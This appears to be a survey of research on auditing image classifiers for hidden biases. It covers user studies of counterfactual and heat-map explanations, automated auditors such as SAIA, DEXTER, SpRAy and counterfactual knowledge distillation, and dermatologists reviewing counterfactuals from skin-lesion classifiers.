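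Participants did worse with concept explanations than they would have by guessing. More people called the background relevant (81%) than the legs (46%) or the colour (32%). Participants often expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and on its own, and were confused when the whole animal was highlighted. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting cannot separate them. This explains the confusion, but not why participants did so much worse than chance.

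#### A weakness of sorted images that the study could not reveal

Almost everyone who saw sorted images found the shape bias, but many missed the colour bias, even though the classifier relied more on colour. This may be because people were noticing patterns in the data. Cubic blocks would fill the columns at the Peeky end whether or not the classifier used shape, because clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks. Colour differed mainly among the ambiguous animals, so it stood out less.

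The same grid of faces could mislead an auditor into thinking that a smile detector uses gender when it does not. Women smile more than men in CelebA, so more women would appear in the columns with high smile scores even if the detector used only the mouth. The study had no attribute that was correlated with the class but unused by the classifier, so it could not measure how often sorted images lead people to make this error. Counterfactuals might have a larger advantage in a test that included such an attribute.

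### How people and a network read the same small change

The background errors offer a rare chance to compare human and automated readings of the same explanations directly. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network on a dataset with no planted biases to predict an animal's attributes from its picture. They ran this observer network on the counterfactuals and recorded the difference between its highest and lowest predictions for each attribute in each row. The average difference was 0.662 for leg position, 0.624 for block shape, 0.440 for colour and 0.045 for background.

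The background change was therefore about a tenth of the colour change. Twenty-nine participants wrote that they saw no change in the background. Another 21 noticed one. Nine of them dismissed it as too small, and 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Those 12 gave 12 of the 13 wrong answers. They had seen the pictures accurately, but assumed that anything that changes in a counterfactual must matter to the classifier.

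The observer network also requires someone to choose how large a change counts as relevant. The choice was easy here because any cut-off between 0.2 and 0.4 would have put all the attributes in the right group. It would be harder for an attribute that the classifier relied on only slightly.

The sizes of the changes also give the wrong order of importance, because shape changed more than colour. A large change may only mean that the attribute usually appears with the class. The measure also counts some of the network's error as change, because it subtracts the lowest reading from the highest. The network's typical error for the background was about 0.01, so a small part of the 0.045 change may be error.

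For a smile detector, the equivalent of the background would be a jaw that gets very slightly heavier each time a smile appears. Someone who noticed this might report a gender bias that the detector does not have. The confounding metric avoids this error by ignoring all partial changes. Comparing the oracle's probabilities with those for an unbiased detector would also avoid the error, but without missing the larger partial changes.

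Making every change larger would not necessarily help, although people tend to make larger edits in their own explanations. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022) collected counterfactuals that people made for handwritten digits and doodles a classifier had got wrong. People made meaningful changes, larger than the smallest possible edit, that brought the picture closer to a typical example of the other class. Editing a face this way might turn an unsmiling woman into a typical smiling man, which would be easy to recognise. But the picture would be weaker evidence of what the detector uses, because typical examples also contain attributes that the detector ignores.

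### Rejecting a bias because it has exceptions

Some participants in the Two4Two study expected every image to support a hypothesis. One who saw sorted images noticed both blue Stretchies and blue Peekies, and reasoned, "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who argued this way missed the colour bias.

Treating a tendency as a strict rule is a mistake because a classifier can combine colour with leg position. A blue Stretchy with its legs clearly outwards still gets the right label, but colour matters when the leg position is ambiguous. Another participant, who saw counterfactuals, wrote that Peekies were more likely to be blue but that this was "not always true". People who thought in terms of likelihood coped better with contradictory examples.

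The same error would be serious in an audit of the biased smile detector. Only 12% of the faces that Progressive Exaggeration edited to smile also changed gender, so an auditor who expected gender to change every time would conclude that the detector was unbiased.

Exceptions can be useful evidence of a bias. Fourteen participants were confused when an animal with an obvious leg position appeared in the "unsure" column. Some other attribute may have been shifting the classifier's score in the opposite direction. A woman with a broad smile and a smile score of 0.5 would be a similar clue, especially if men with the same smile scored 0.9.

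The order of the examples may matter as well. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, a study with 713 participants, varied whether people saw correct or wrong explanations first. The order had a limited but significant effect on how often people agreed with the model. Showing each reviewer the explanations in a different random order would keep this effect from favouring one verdict.

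### Warning some people and not others

Participants in the Two4Two study had a list that included the right answers. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested people without such help. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group that the classifier might be using misleading signals and gave the other group no warning.

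The classifiers identified dog breeds. To create a biased one, Adebayo and colleagues added a signal, such as a text tag, to the training images of one breed. They then tested whether the classifier relied on the signal by adding it to images that the classifier had assigned to other breeds. They called a classifier "spurious" if this switched more than 85% of the images to the breed linked to the signal, and "normal" if every signal they tested switched fewer than 10%.

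Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the classifier's predictions. The first kind was a heat map from SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many slightly noisy copies of an image. The second was a concept score from TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept the user chooses, such as floppy ears. The third was a ranking of the training images that most influenced a prediction. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

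| Explanation | Unbiased, no warning | Biased, no warning | Unbiased, with warning | Biased, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group clearly rejected the biased classifier without a warning, and only the group that saw concept scores did so after a warning, with a median rating of 2. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanation methods can reveal reliance on a visible signal if the user knows which signal to look for, but are ineffective when the signal is unknown.

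Among people who were not warned about the bias, heat maps and concept scores lowered the biased classifier's median rating from 4 to 3 but left the unbiased one at 4. These explanations may have made people doubt the biased classifier more without making them confident enough to reject it. The ratings for influential training images don't suggest even this effect, because both classifiers received a 3.

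A recommendation is also an indirect measure of whether someone has found a bias. In pilot studies for Two4Two, Sixt and colleagues found that people considered a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased. Some of the people who gave a 3 or 4 may have noticed the signal and decided the classifier worked well enough anyway.

#### Why an unknown signal is hard to find

Each method needs the user to make the right choice beforehand. A heat map can highlight a tag only if the user picks an image that contains one. A concept score for the tag exists only if the user thinks of testing it. The ranking of training images reveals the bias when the user starts from a tagged image and notices that the most influential training images have tags too.

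A heat map may highlight the tag even if the classifier ignores it, so finding a tagged image is not enough to reveal the bias. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an ideal map that marked only the tag, using a similarity measure on which identical images score 1. For the dog photographs, the maps scored from 0.71 to 0.88 for the biased classifier and from 0.73 to 0.81 for the unbiased one, depending on the method. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little basis for telling the two classifiers apart.

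A tag appears in only a few photographs, but every face shows some cues to gender, so an auditor does not have to search for photographs that contain the signal. A heat map would still be hard to interpret because the cues to gender overlap with the cues to smiling.

The study did not include counterfactual images, which can reveal an attribute that nobody chose to test. It therefore cannot show whether someone who had not been warned about the attribute would recognise and report it from such images.

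More recent work on faces also gives little reason to rely on heat maps. In *Do explanations expose bias?*, Rodrigues, Ehinger and colleagues (2025) showed 40 people layer-wise relevance propagation maps from fair and biased face-recognition models. The biased models were trained on data that showed either light-skinned or dark-skinned faces only from the front. Participants favoured the fair model 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when the dark-skinned faces were shown only from the front, but favoured the biased model 58.1% of the time when the light-skinned faces were. Their confidence was not reliably related to the models' fairness.

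That experiment linked pose with skin tone, and its participants compared two models, which an auditor with a single smile detector cannot do. Its result still fits the wider pattern in Fel's own user tests, reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), where heat maps were enough to identify biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones. Gender in a face is probably a complex case, unlike a watermark in a corner.

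### Seeing an irrelevant feature without objecting to it

Even an explanation that plainly points to the wrong feature may not change people's judgement. In a study of 457 American clinicians, conducted in 2022 and 2023, some received predictions from biased models for patients with possible pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 clinicians were given explanations and 231 were not. The biased models lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, but did not help the clinicians regain the lost accuracy.

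In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) examined this problem more directly. They told 59 participants about an AI system that classified photographs of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. They simulated the system, which gave them full control over its apparent reasoning. To explain each decision, they showed five other photographs that supposedly activated the system in a similar way. The system was using any feature that all five shared with the original photograph and ignoring any that varied.

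Three of the features were relevant to danger, and the background was not. A good system should therefore keep the relevant features constant and let the background vary. Participants rated how well the system had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Feature | Average rating when it stayed the same | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
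| What the person was doing | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

Participants rated the system higher for retaining the relevant features, but did not rate it lower for retaining the background. The difference of 1.4 points is not statistically significant. An average could conceal strong preferences in opposite directions, so Müller and Klausing also looked at individuals. For 40 of the 59 participants, the background changed the average rating by less than five points. Of the other 19, 14 preferred the background to stay the same and five preferred it to vary.

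In some combinations, people favoured the wrong behaviour. They gave higher ratings to a constant background when the distance varied, and the preference was clearest when the direction also varied but the person's action stayed the same. In these cases, the system was using the scenery instead of the most important features. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have wanted at least something to match.

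Another possible reason is that people answered an easier question, asking what matters for danger instead of what the system used. The background does not matter for danger, so they ignored it, even though a constant background was the evidence of a fault. They had been warned in a training video that explanations could be too similar to the original image, and that this raised doubts about how the system would cope with other images.

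For a smile detector, the equivalent would be five faces, all men, that supposedly share the features behind the answer "smiling". A viewer thinking only about smiling might check the mouths, see five smiles and approve. Gender could be harder to overlook than scenery, because people pay attention to it and know that programs can discriminate. We cannot tell from the railway study how much that would help. Its participants were also novices, and it measured their approval of the system but not what they had noticed.

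People's approval of a model can change for reasons unrelated to what the model does. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) found that padding in explanations could persuade people that a biased model was fair and useful. In *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025), a series of studies with 818 non-experts, better comprehension of the explanations was associated with lower trust in biased models. Both papers studied predictions from tabular data rather than images. Their findings are a reason to ask participants which attribute a classifier uses as well as whether they trust it.

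### Letting people search for themselves

An open search comes closest to finding a bias that nobody has named. In *Interactive Discovery and Exploration of Visual Bias in Generative Text-to-Image Models* (2025), four experts in AI, media ethics and digital humanism used a tool called ViBEx to explore sets of generated images. They tested concepts they chose themselves and listed those they considered biased. Three of them examined gender and linked long hair and bare skin with women, and one expert linked "happy" with men.

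An audit of a smile detector would need unprompted findings like this, but the researchers had not planted the biases, so they could not count how many the experts missed. An association in a generator's images also differs from a classifier's reliance on an attribute. Pictures in which the men look happier show the association directly, but reliance on gender shows up only if changing the gender changes the smile score.

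Non-experts can recognise a gender bias in such collections too, at least when someone has summarised them. *GLEaN* (2026) showed people either portraits or tables summarising an image generator's output. Both groups reported significant gender bias in four of the five categories tested, and the portrait group also reported a male bias in the fifth. For a smile detector, a summary could show how often gender changed across hundreds of counterfactuals, next to a random sample of the faces. This would make it harder to dismiss the bias because of a few exceptions.

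A study of unprompted discovery could take most of its design from Sixt and colleagues. One group would see counterfactuals and another would see faces sorted by smile score, each from either a biased or an unbiased smile detector. Participants would first describe in their own words what influenced the detector, then answer questions about named attributes. The descriptions would measure discovery, and comparing them with the later answers would show how much naming the attributes helped. Sixt and colleagues estimated that repeating their study with one explanation method and the sorted-image baseline would cost about £1,400.

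## Automated reviewers that name the bias

An oracle classifier can detect changes only in attributes it was trained to recognise, and people often miss a bias or report one that isn't there. Some newer systems use a language model to propose the attribute and describe it.

A method that relies on a fixed list of captions can only report biases that the list describes. In *Caption-Driven Explainability*, Koller, Dravid and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell fives from eights when every five was red and every eight was green. They transplanted parts of it into CLIP, an image-and-text model, and compared how well the digits matched captions about shape and captions about colour. The digits matched the colour captions better with this classifier, but the shape captions better with a second one trained on grey digits. If the first classifier had relied on stroke thickness instead,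 the method could not have reported it, because nobody had written a caption about thickness.

### SAIA: guessing, testing and starting again

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) presents SAIA, an agent that writes its own list. In an agent, a language model decides what to do next, does it by running code, and reads the result. SAIA used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that is now several generations old, so the results probably understate what a current model could do.

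SAIA starts with a classifier and a target, such as "tie", and works through four steps:

1. It looks up the photographs in ImageNet that the classifier scores highest for the target.
2. It lists features that might explain the high scores.
3. It tests each one by generating new images from written descriptions or by editing existing images, for example to change the colour of a suit.
4. It reads the classifier's scores, revises the list and repeats the tests until it can state a conclusion in one sentence.

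A second stage tests the conclusion on new images. A separate copy of the language model writes ten descriptions of images that should score high and ten of images that should score low. All twenty include the target, but only the first ten include the suspected attribute. An image generator turns the descriptions into images, and the classifier scores them. If the two groups' average scores are too close, SAIA examines the images that didn't score as expected and begins another round.

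In one run, SAIA first concluded that a teddy bear detector gave higher scores in educational settings. In the new images, bears scored highest when a child was playing with them, so SAIA changed its hypothesis to interaction with children. Most runs end after two to four rounds, and a full ten rounds cost about $3.

SAIA needs only the classifier's scores. To audit a smile detector, it could compare the detector's scores on generated images of smiling men and smiling women, though Li and colleagues did not try this.

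SAIA also gets a hint, because its instructions tell it to find biases and list some kinds to consider, including "race, gender, age". If it reported that a smile detector relied on gender, the finding would be partly prompted, though SAIA would still have had to pick gender from a very large number of possibilities.

### 130 test models with a known bias

To test SAIA, Li and colleagues assembled 130 object detectors with planted biases. They built each one from two existing models, an object detector and a second model that checks for the planted attribute, rather than training the bias into a network. For gender and age, the second model is FairFace, a face classifier.

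Suppose the test model is a tie detector that relies on the wearer being a man. An image with no tie gets a low, random score. If a man is wearing the tie, the model returns the object detector's score unchanged. If a woman is wearing it, the model reduces that score by a fraction *α*. (Li and colleagues call *α* a multiplication factor, but they also say that higher values mean stronger reliance, which fits a reduction.) A tie that would score 0.8 on a man scores 0.08 on a woman when *α* is 0.9, and 0.4 when *α* is 0.5.

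The 18 kinds of planted reliance cover five colours, two materials, six settings, the state of the object (such as a flying kite), and whether the person with the object is male, female, young or old. Li and colleagues built two versions of the demographic models, one that follows a stereotype and one that reverses it. For example, one apron detector responds more strongly to aprons on women, and the other to aprons on men.

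SAIA was compared with three alternatives: an agent with the same tools and language model but no second stage, a set of ten such agents from which only the best answer was kept, and a method that only described the images that scored highest. The main measure was how often a description correctly predicted whether a new image would score high or low. SAIA's descriptions improved over the rounds and ended ahead of all three alternatives, for both strong and weak reliance.

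Some of that improvement comes from SAIA revising its answer until it passes a test very similar to the one used to score it. The ten-agent comparison partly controls for this, since it also picks the answer that predicts best. SAIA's lead was smaller on a different measure, in which GPT-4 saw the true bias and chose which of two descriptions was closer to it. When the classifier relied strongly on the bias, GPT-4 chose SAIA's description about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

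SAIA did worse on the reversed demographic models than on the stereotypical ones, although its answers again improved with more rounds. Li and colleagues suggest that the language model's own expectations narrow the hypotheses it proposes. The planted bias in the smile detector is also a reversal, since it ties smiling to men. An agent's first hypothesis might therefore be that the detector favours women. The test images could still correct this, because those of women would score lower than those of men.

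Classifiers with two biases were harder for SAIA. Li and colleagues built five that gave a full score only when both attributes were present, for example to a tie worn by a man in an office, and five that needed only one of the two. SAIA found both attributes in four of the first five but in only one of the second five. The agent without the second stage never found both. Li and colleagues think SAIA tends to stop once it has found one attribute that works, so a classifier in which it finds one bias may still have another.

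#### What the test models leave out

All 130 models have a planted bias, so the benchmark cannot show how often SAIA would report a bias in an unbiased classifier. This matters because SAIA returns the hypothesis that came closest even if none passes after ten rounds. An auditor would have to check how well the final hypothesis did on the test images, and ideally run SAIA on an unbiased classifier too.

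The planted biases are also simpler than learned ones. In the benchmark, a tie can score lower when a woman wears it, but a man without a tie never scores as if he had one. A smile detector that learned from smiling men could both miss women's smiles and detect smiles on unsmiling men. SAIA's second stage would be poorly suited to finding these false detections, because all twenty of its test images contain the target. A learned bias may also depend on a mixture of jaw, hair and makeup that no single word describes well, whereas FairFace gives the test model a clear answer of "man" or "woman".

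Li and colleagues also tried SAIA on two ordinary models. It reported that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms and that YOLOv8, an object detector, recognises pedestrians partly by crosswalks. They then checked these findings on real photographs. YOLOv8's average score for pedestrians was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one, a bigger gap than in the generated images (0.54 and 0.33). CLIP's average score for teachers was 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without one, a smaller gap than in the generated images (0.22 and 0.17). Real photographs with and without a crosswalk can differ in other ways, such as how far away the pedestrian is, so we cannot attribute the whole pedestrian gap to the crosswalk.

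### DEXTER: finding the words that excite a classifier

SAIA proposes an attribute and then tests it. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the classifier's score to choose the words of an image prompt. It starts with a sentence with gaps, such as "a picture of a ___ with ___ and ___". BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, fills the gaps, and the image generator Stable Diffusion draws the result. The classifier scores the picture, and DEXTER adjusts a list of numbers that steers BERT's choice of words to make the next picture score higher.

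For a single class, the loss is

*L* = −ln *P*(class | image) − Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ln *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>).

The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident that the picture belongs to the class. It works badly on its own because the gradient is very weak by the time it has passed back through the classifier and the image generator to the numbers that steer BERT. The second term gives the gradient a shorter route. DEXTER stores the most successful word so far for each gap, *y*<sub>*i*</sub>, and rewards BERT for giving that word a high probability, *s*<sub>*i*</sub>(*y*<sub>*i*</sub>). It averages a word's success over all its attempts, so one lucky picture is not enough. With several gaps to fill, the classifier assigned 12% of pictures to the intended class without the second term and 75% with it.

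DEXTER needs no photographs, but it does need the classifier's gradients, and it takes about ten minutes per class on high-end processors.

On a CelebA blond-hair classifier, four DEXTER runs for the class "blond" ended with the words "woman", "person", "head" and "girl", although nobody had told DEXTER to consider gender. Carnemolla and colleagues used these words to sort the training photographs into likely majority and minority groups, then retrained the classifier with extra weight on the groups where it did worst. Accuracy in the worst group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% for ordinary training and 90.0% for the same kind of retraining with the true group labels.

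#### Reports on a biased and an unbiased age classifier

To produce a full report on a class, DEXTER generates 50 images that the classifier assigns to that class. GPT-4o mini captions each one, and a second copy of it reads the captions and describes what the classifier seems to use. The report must end by stating whether the class is biased.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested this on two classifiers that separate people aged 20–29 from people aged 50–59. They trained one on equal numbers of men and women, and the other on data with too many men in the younger group and too many women in the older one. They then asked 100 crowd workers and GPT-4 to rate the four reports from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

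| Classifier and age group | Conclusion of the report | People's rating | GPT-4's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased, 20–29 | Possibly biased in skin tone, facial features and towards men | 4.20 | 4.29 |
| Biased, 50–59 | Biased towards youthful looks, lighter skin and women | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Unbiased, 20–29 | No significant bias | 3.89 | 4.80 |
| Unbiased, 50–59 | Not biased, though many faces look serious | 3.88 | 4.19 |

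All four verdicts are right, and both reports on the biased classifier give the correct direction of the gender bias. But the report on the younger group mentions men last and only as a "slight focus", after two biases that nobody had planted. These two biases could be real, or they could come from Stable Diffusion or the language model. A report that lists skin tone, looks and gender has a good chance of including the right answer by luck, and four reports are too few to rule out luck.

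The ratings do not show that people could detect the bias from the reports, because people knew from the question how the researchers had trained the classifier and judged whether the description identified the presence or absence of gender bias. Nobody rated a report with the wrong verdict, so we cannot tell how much lower one would have scored. In a harder test, people would have to work out which classifier each report described.

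Carnemolla and colleagues also found the human and GPT-4 ratings statistically equivalent within a margin of half a point. The averages, 4.01 and 4.48, differed by 0.47, just inside that margin, but the ratings for the unbiased classifier's younger group differed by 0.91.

### Invented explanations and shared biases

A language model can write a convincing report about something the classifier doesn't use. To check for this, Carnemolla and colleagues took the most prominent visual cue from DEXTER's report on each of 30 ImageNet classes. For each class, they generated 100 pictures from the prompt "a picture of a [class name]" and another 100 with the cue added to the prompt. On average, the classifier recognised 65% of the pictures from the plain prompts and 81% of those with the cue. Adding the cue raised recognition in 20 classes, made no difference in seven that were already at 100%, and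 lowered it in three. The clearest failure was "rifle", where adding "individuals in dark clothing" lowered recognition by 17 percentage points.

The improvement shows that most cues were connected with the class, but a cue can raise the recognition rate without revealing a bias. For the hockey puck, the classifier recognised none of the pictures generated from the plain prompt but 79% of those generated with the cue. The generator may simply have drawn the wrong object for "puck" until the cue made the meaning clear.

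A bias in the image generator is harder to spot because it can look the same as a bias in the classifier. DEXTER may have produced the word "woman" for the blond-hair classifier because the classifier relies on gender. Or Stable Diffusion may draw blond hair more often when prompted for a woman than for a man, so that DEXTER would produce "woman" even if the classifier used only hair. To separate the two, an auditor could generate dark-haired women and dark-haired men and compare the classifier's scores for each group.

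Carnemolla and colleagues tested whether DEXTER could recover from a misleading start, for example, by giving it "lion" as the first remembered word for the class "tiger". Its success rate hardly changed. This rules out one way for an error to spread, but the generator has the same tendencies wherever the search starts.

Li and colleagues tested this problem more directly with the tie detector that relies on men. Their image generator almost always drew a man when asked for "a person wearing a tie", which leaves SAIA with no women to compare. They replaced "a person" with "a man" in some prompts and "a woman" in the rest, varying the share with "a man" from 0% to 100%. SAIA found the bias at every setting but took more rounds when the generator drew mostly men. In another test, they blanked out half of SAIA's requests to the generator, so it returned unrelated pictures. SAIA noticed the problem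 in 80% of these trials, and often switched to editing real photographs instead.

Auditing with a second generator offers some protection. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes an experiment with classifiers that detect fluid around the lungs but have learned to rely on the view from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers retrained the classifiers with images from one generator and audited them with another. With a single generator, a classifier could have passed the audit by adapting to that generator's quirks.

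### SpRAy: sorting heat maps into strategies

Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), the older technique that sorts heat maps into groups, also looks for biases that nobody specified in advance. It does not name them, so a person has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

To form the groups, SpRAy first measures how similar each pair of heat maps is. A common formula for the similarity of maps *h*<sub>*i*</sub> and *h*<sub>*j*</sub> is

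*s*<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(−‖*h*<sub>*i*</sub> − *h*<sub>*j*</sub>‖² / 2*σ*²).

Identical maps score 1, maps separated by the chosen width *σ* score 0.61, and maps three times as far apart score 0.01. SpRAy links each map to its nearest neighbours and uses these links to place the images in a low-dimensional space, where closely linked images lie near each other. A clustering program, or a person looking at a plot, then divides them into groups.

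Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could find the rare images that break a misleading link, such as unsmiling faces with a strong watermark. Most of their datasets had 1,000 images, with only ten in each rare group. The table shows how many of the images SpRAy placed in the two rare groups belonged there.

| Target attribute | Confounding attribute | True size of the rare groups | Images that belonged there |
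|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 10 and 10 | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling | Watermark | 10 and 10 | 20% and 58% |
| Follicle maturity | Follicle size | 125 and 114 | 76% and 63% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 10 and 10 | No usable groups |

SpRAy worked well only when the confounding attribute was very simple. For unsmiling faces with a strong watermark, it picked out 30 images, and six of them were correct. Ten men with blond hair may not have enough in common for their heat maps to form a group.

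Even these results took a lot of human help. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender tried many settings and then drew the boundaries by hand on plots of the images. They also knew which attribute they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without this knowledge could have reproduced the results.

For the blond-hair classifiers, SpRAy often grouped the photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat this as a failure to find gender, but suspect that background colour happened to be linked to hair colour in their small sample. SpRAy may therefore have found a second bias, but they could not check this without background labels.

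*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a more automatic way to look inside a network. The method maps how strongly the concepts in a vision transformer influence one another, then searches for concepts that the network relies on for a class but that rarely appear with that class in unbiased data. Its examples include ImageNet's freight car and hummingbird classes. The search might miss a smile detector's reliance on gender, because about half the smiling faces in a balanced dataset are men's, so masculine features are not rare among them.

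### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

An auditor can also correct a bias without naming it. In counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), a teacher, either a person or another program, judges only the target attribute. For a smile detector, the teacher decides whether the person's expression has changed in each counterfactual.

Suppose the detector classifies a woman as not smiling, and the generator changes the classification to "smiling" by giving her a heavier jaw and shorter hair. Her mouth is still closed, so the teacher marks the picture as a false counterfactual, and CFKD adds it to the training data with the label "not smiling". The detector now has an example of an unsmiling man, which its original training data lacked. If the generator had added a smile instead, the teacher would have marked the counterfactual as true, and CFKD would have discarded it. After many such judgements,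 CFKD retrains the detector on the enlarged dataset.

This works even if a group is empty. Delzer and Bender point out that the other correction methods in their study need some examples that break the link, while CFKD can generate them.

They compared CFKD with four other methods, all of which received the true group labels. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups. "Both classes" means the confounding attribute matched the target in 98% of cases in each class, and "one class" means it did so in only one class and was evenly split in the other.

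| Target and confounding attribute | Before correction | After CFKD | Best of the other four | Worst group, before and after CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling, watermark (both classes) | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 7.3% → 51.2% |
| Smiling, watermark (one class) | 59.4% | 86.6% | 80.5% | 1.0% → 84.4% |
| Blond hair, gender (both classes) | 72.7% | 79.1% | 74.5% | 38.2% → 52.1% |
| Blond hair, gender (one class) | 76.2% | 87.2% | 78.6% | 40.6% → 67.9% |
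| Follicle maturity, size | 72.5% | 83.9% | 82.7% | 48.1% → 66.7% |
| Cancer, hospital (both classes) | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% | 9.2% → 45.9% |
| Cancer, hospital (one class) | 75.4% | 75.4% | 81.8% | 42.1% → 36.2% |

CFKD was the only method that made much difference to the average accuracy of the blond-hair classifiers, where the confounding attribute was gender. But when gender and hair color were linked in both classes, the corrected classifier still got almost half of its worst group wrong.

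The other methods did even worse when they used SpRAy's groups instead of the true labels. On the smiling task with a watermark in both classes, their best result fell from 68.7% to 64.6%.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Bender is one of the inventors of CFKD, so the study is not fully independent, although Delzer and Bender searched much more widely for good settings for some of the competing methods than for CFKD. The teacher was also an oracle classifier trained on balanced data rather than a person, so the results show what CFKD can do with an accurate teacher. With four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, a human teacher would have to judge 4,000, which would take about five and a half hours at five seconds each.

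CFKD failed on tissue images in which the hospital's staining colour was linked to cancer in one class. Average accuracy did not improve, and accuracy on the worst group fell. Delzer and Bender looked at the counterfactuals but could not find the cause, because they lacked the expertise to judge whether altered tissue still looked cancerous.

The teacher's judgements also provide a rough test for bias. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* defines feedback accuracy as the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. If the teacher accepts 60 of 100 counterfactuals for a smile detector, the other 40 changed the detector's answer without changing the smile. The auditor can inspect those 40 to see what changed instead.

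A detector with high feedback accuracy may still be biased, however. If a counterfactual turns an unsmiling woman into a smiling man, the teacher will accept it because the smile is real, even though the change of gender may have caused much of the change in the detector's prediction. Many of the faces that Progressive Exaggeration produced for the biased smile detector could be accepted this way. CFKD reduces the risk by using SCE, the generator that tries to change one feature at a time, but the teacher never has to consider gender.

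## Expert review of counterfactuals from medical image classifiers

Delzer and Bender could not determine why CFKD failed on their tissue images because they lacked the training to judge whether an altered sample still looked cancerous. Two other teams, working with classifiers that had no deliberately planted bias, asked medical specialists to review generated images. In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) consulted dermatologists about skin-lesion classifiers. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2024) consulted a panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists about classifiers of eye photographs and chest X-rays.

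### Two dermatologists and five skin-lesion classifiers

The dermatologists' task concerned melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, and harmless marks that resemble it, such as moles. Of the five classifiers, two came from the smartphone apps Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two were the academic models DeepDerm and ModelDerm, and the fifth was a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a thesis with a revised account of the study, DeGrave (2024) reports that none performed satisfactorily on 282 images from outside their training data.

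The researchers made the counterfactuals with a modified version of Progressive Exaggeration. Its discriminator no longer receives the score bin, so training no longer rewards the generator for adding features that are common in a bin but irrelevant to the classifier.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, an earlier version of the study by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, describes a test of this change. The researchers trained a melanoma classifier on ordinary images, then added a red dot to every melanoma image in the generators' training data. The classifier had never seen the dot, so it was unlikely to rely on it. The original type of generator still altered the dot, but the modified one did not. Rodríguez and colleagues had warned of this error, and the result is another reason to doubt that all the gender changes in the faces generated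 by Singla and colleagues came from the smile detector.

The researchers also cut the weight on the cycle loss from 100 to 3, because differences between the images were hard to see at the original setting. The higher weight may help explain why the gender changes in the smile detector's faces were so subtle.

Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, reviewed pairs of images. Each pair showed the same lesion, but a classifier rated one image benign and the other malignant. The reviewers did not know which was which, or which classifier had rated them. They said which image looked more like melanoma, then described the differences in their own words. After each had reviewed 100 pairs, the researchers turned these descriptions into a list of options, but the reviewers could still add new ones. Singla and colleagues' crowd workers, by contrast, could only choose between "smile" and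 "smile and gender".

The review covered 100 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of skin, and 92 ordinary photographs. Each image had one pair for each of five classifiers, for a total of 960 pairs. Reviewing 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours. An image was included only if the generators produced a usable pair for all five classifiers, so the results leave out lesions that any one generator handled badly.

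### Disease signs and doubtful cues

| Feature | Link with the melanoma score | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Higher, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually higher | Accepted sign |
| Blue-white veil on the lesion | Higher, most clearly for the competition model | Accepted sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Higher or lower, depending on the classifier | Possible sun damage, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
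| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually lower in dermoscopic images, sometimes higher in photographs | No established role |
| Pinker image | Higher or lower, depending on the classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Higher in photographs | Unclear: skin tone, shadow or lighting |

A darker lesion was the most common difference between the counterfactual images for every classifier. ModelDerm, which was never trained on dermoscopic images, treated darker lesions in them as less likely to be melanoma. A reviewer without medical training could have seen the change in colour but might not have known that the classifier had reversed the relationship between darkness and melanoma.

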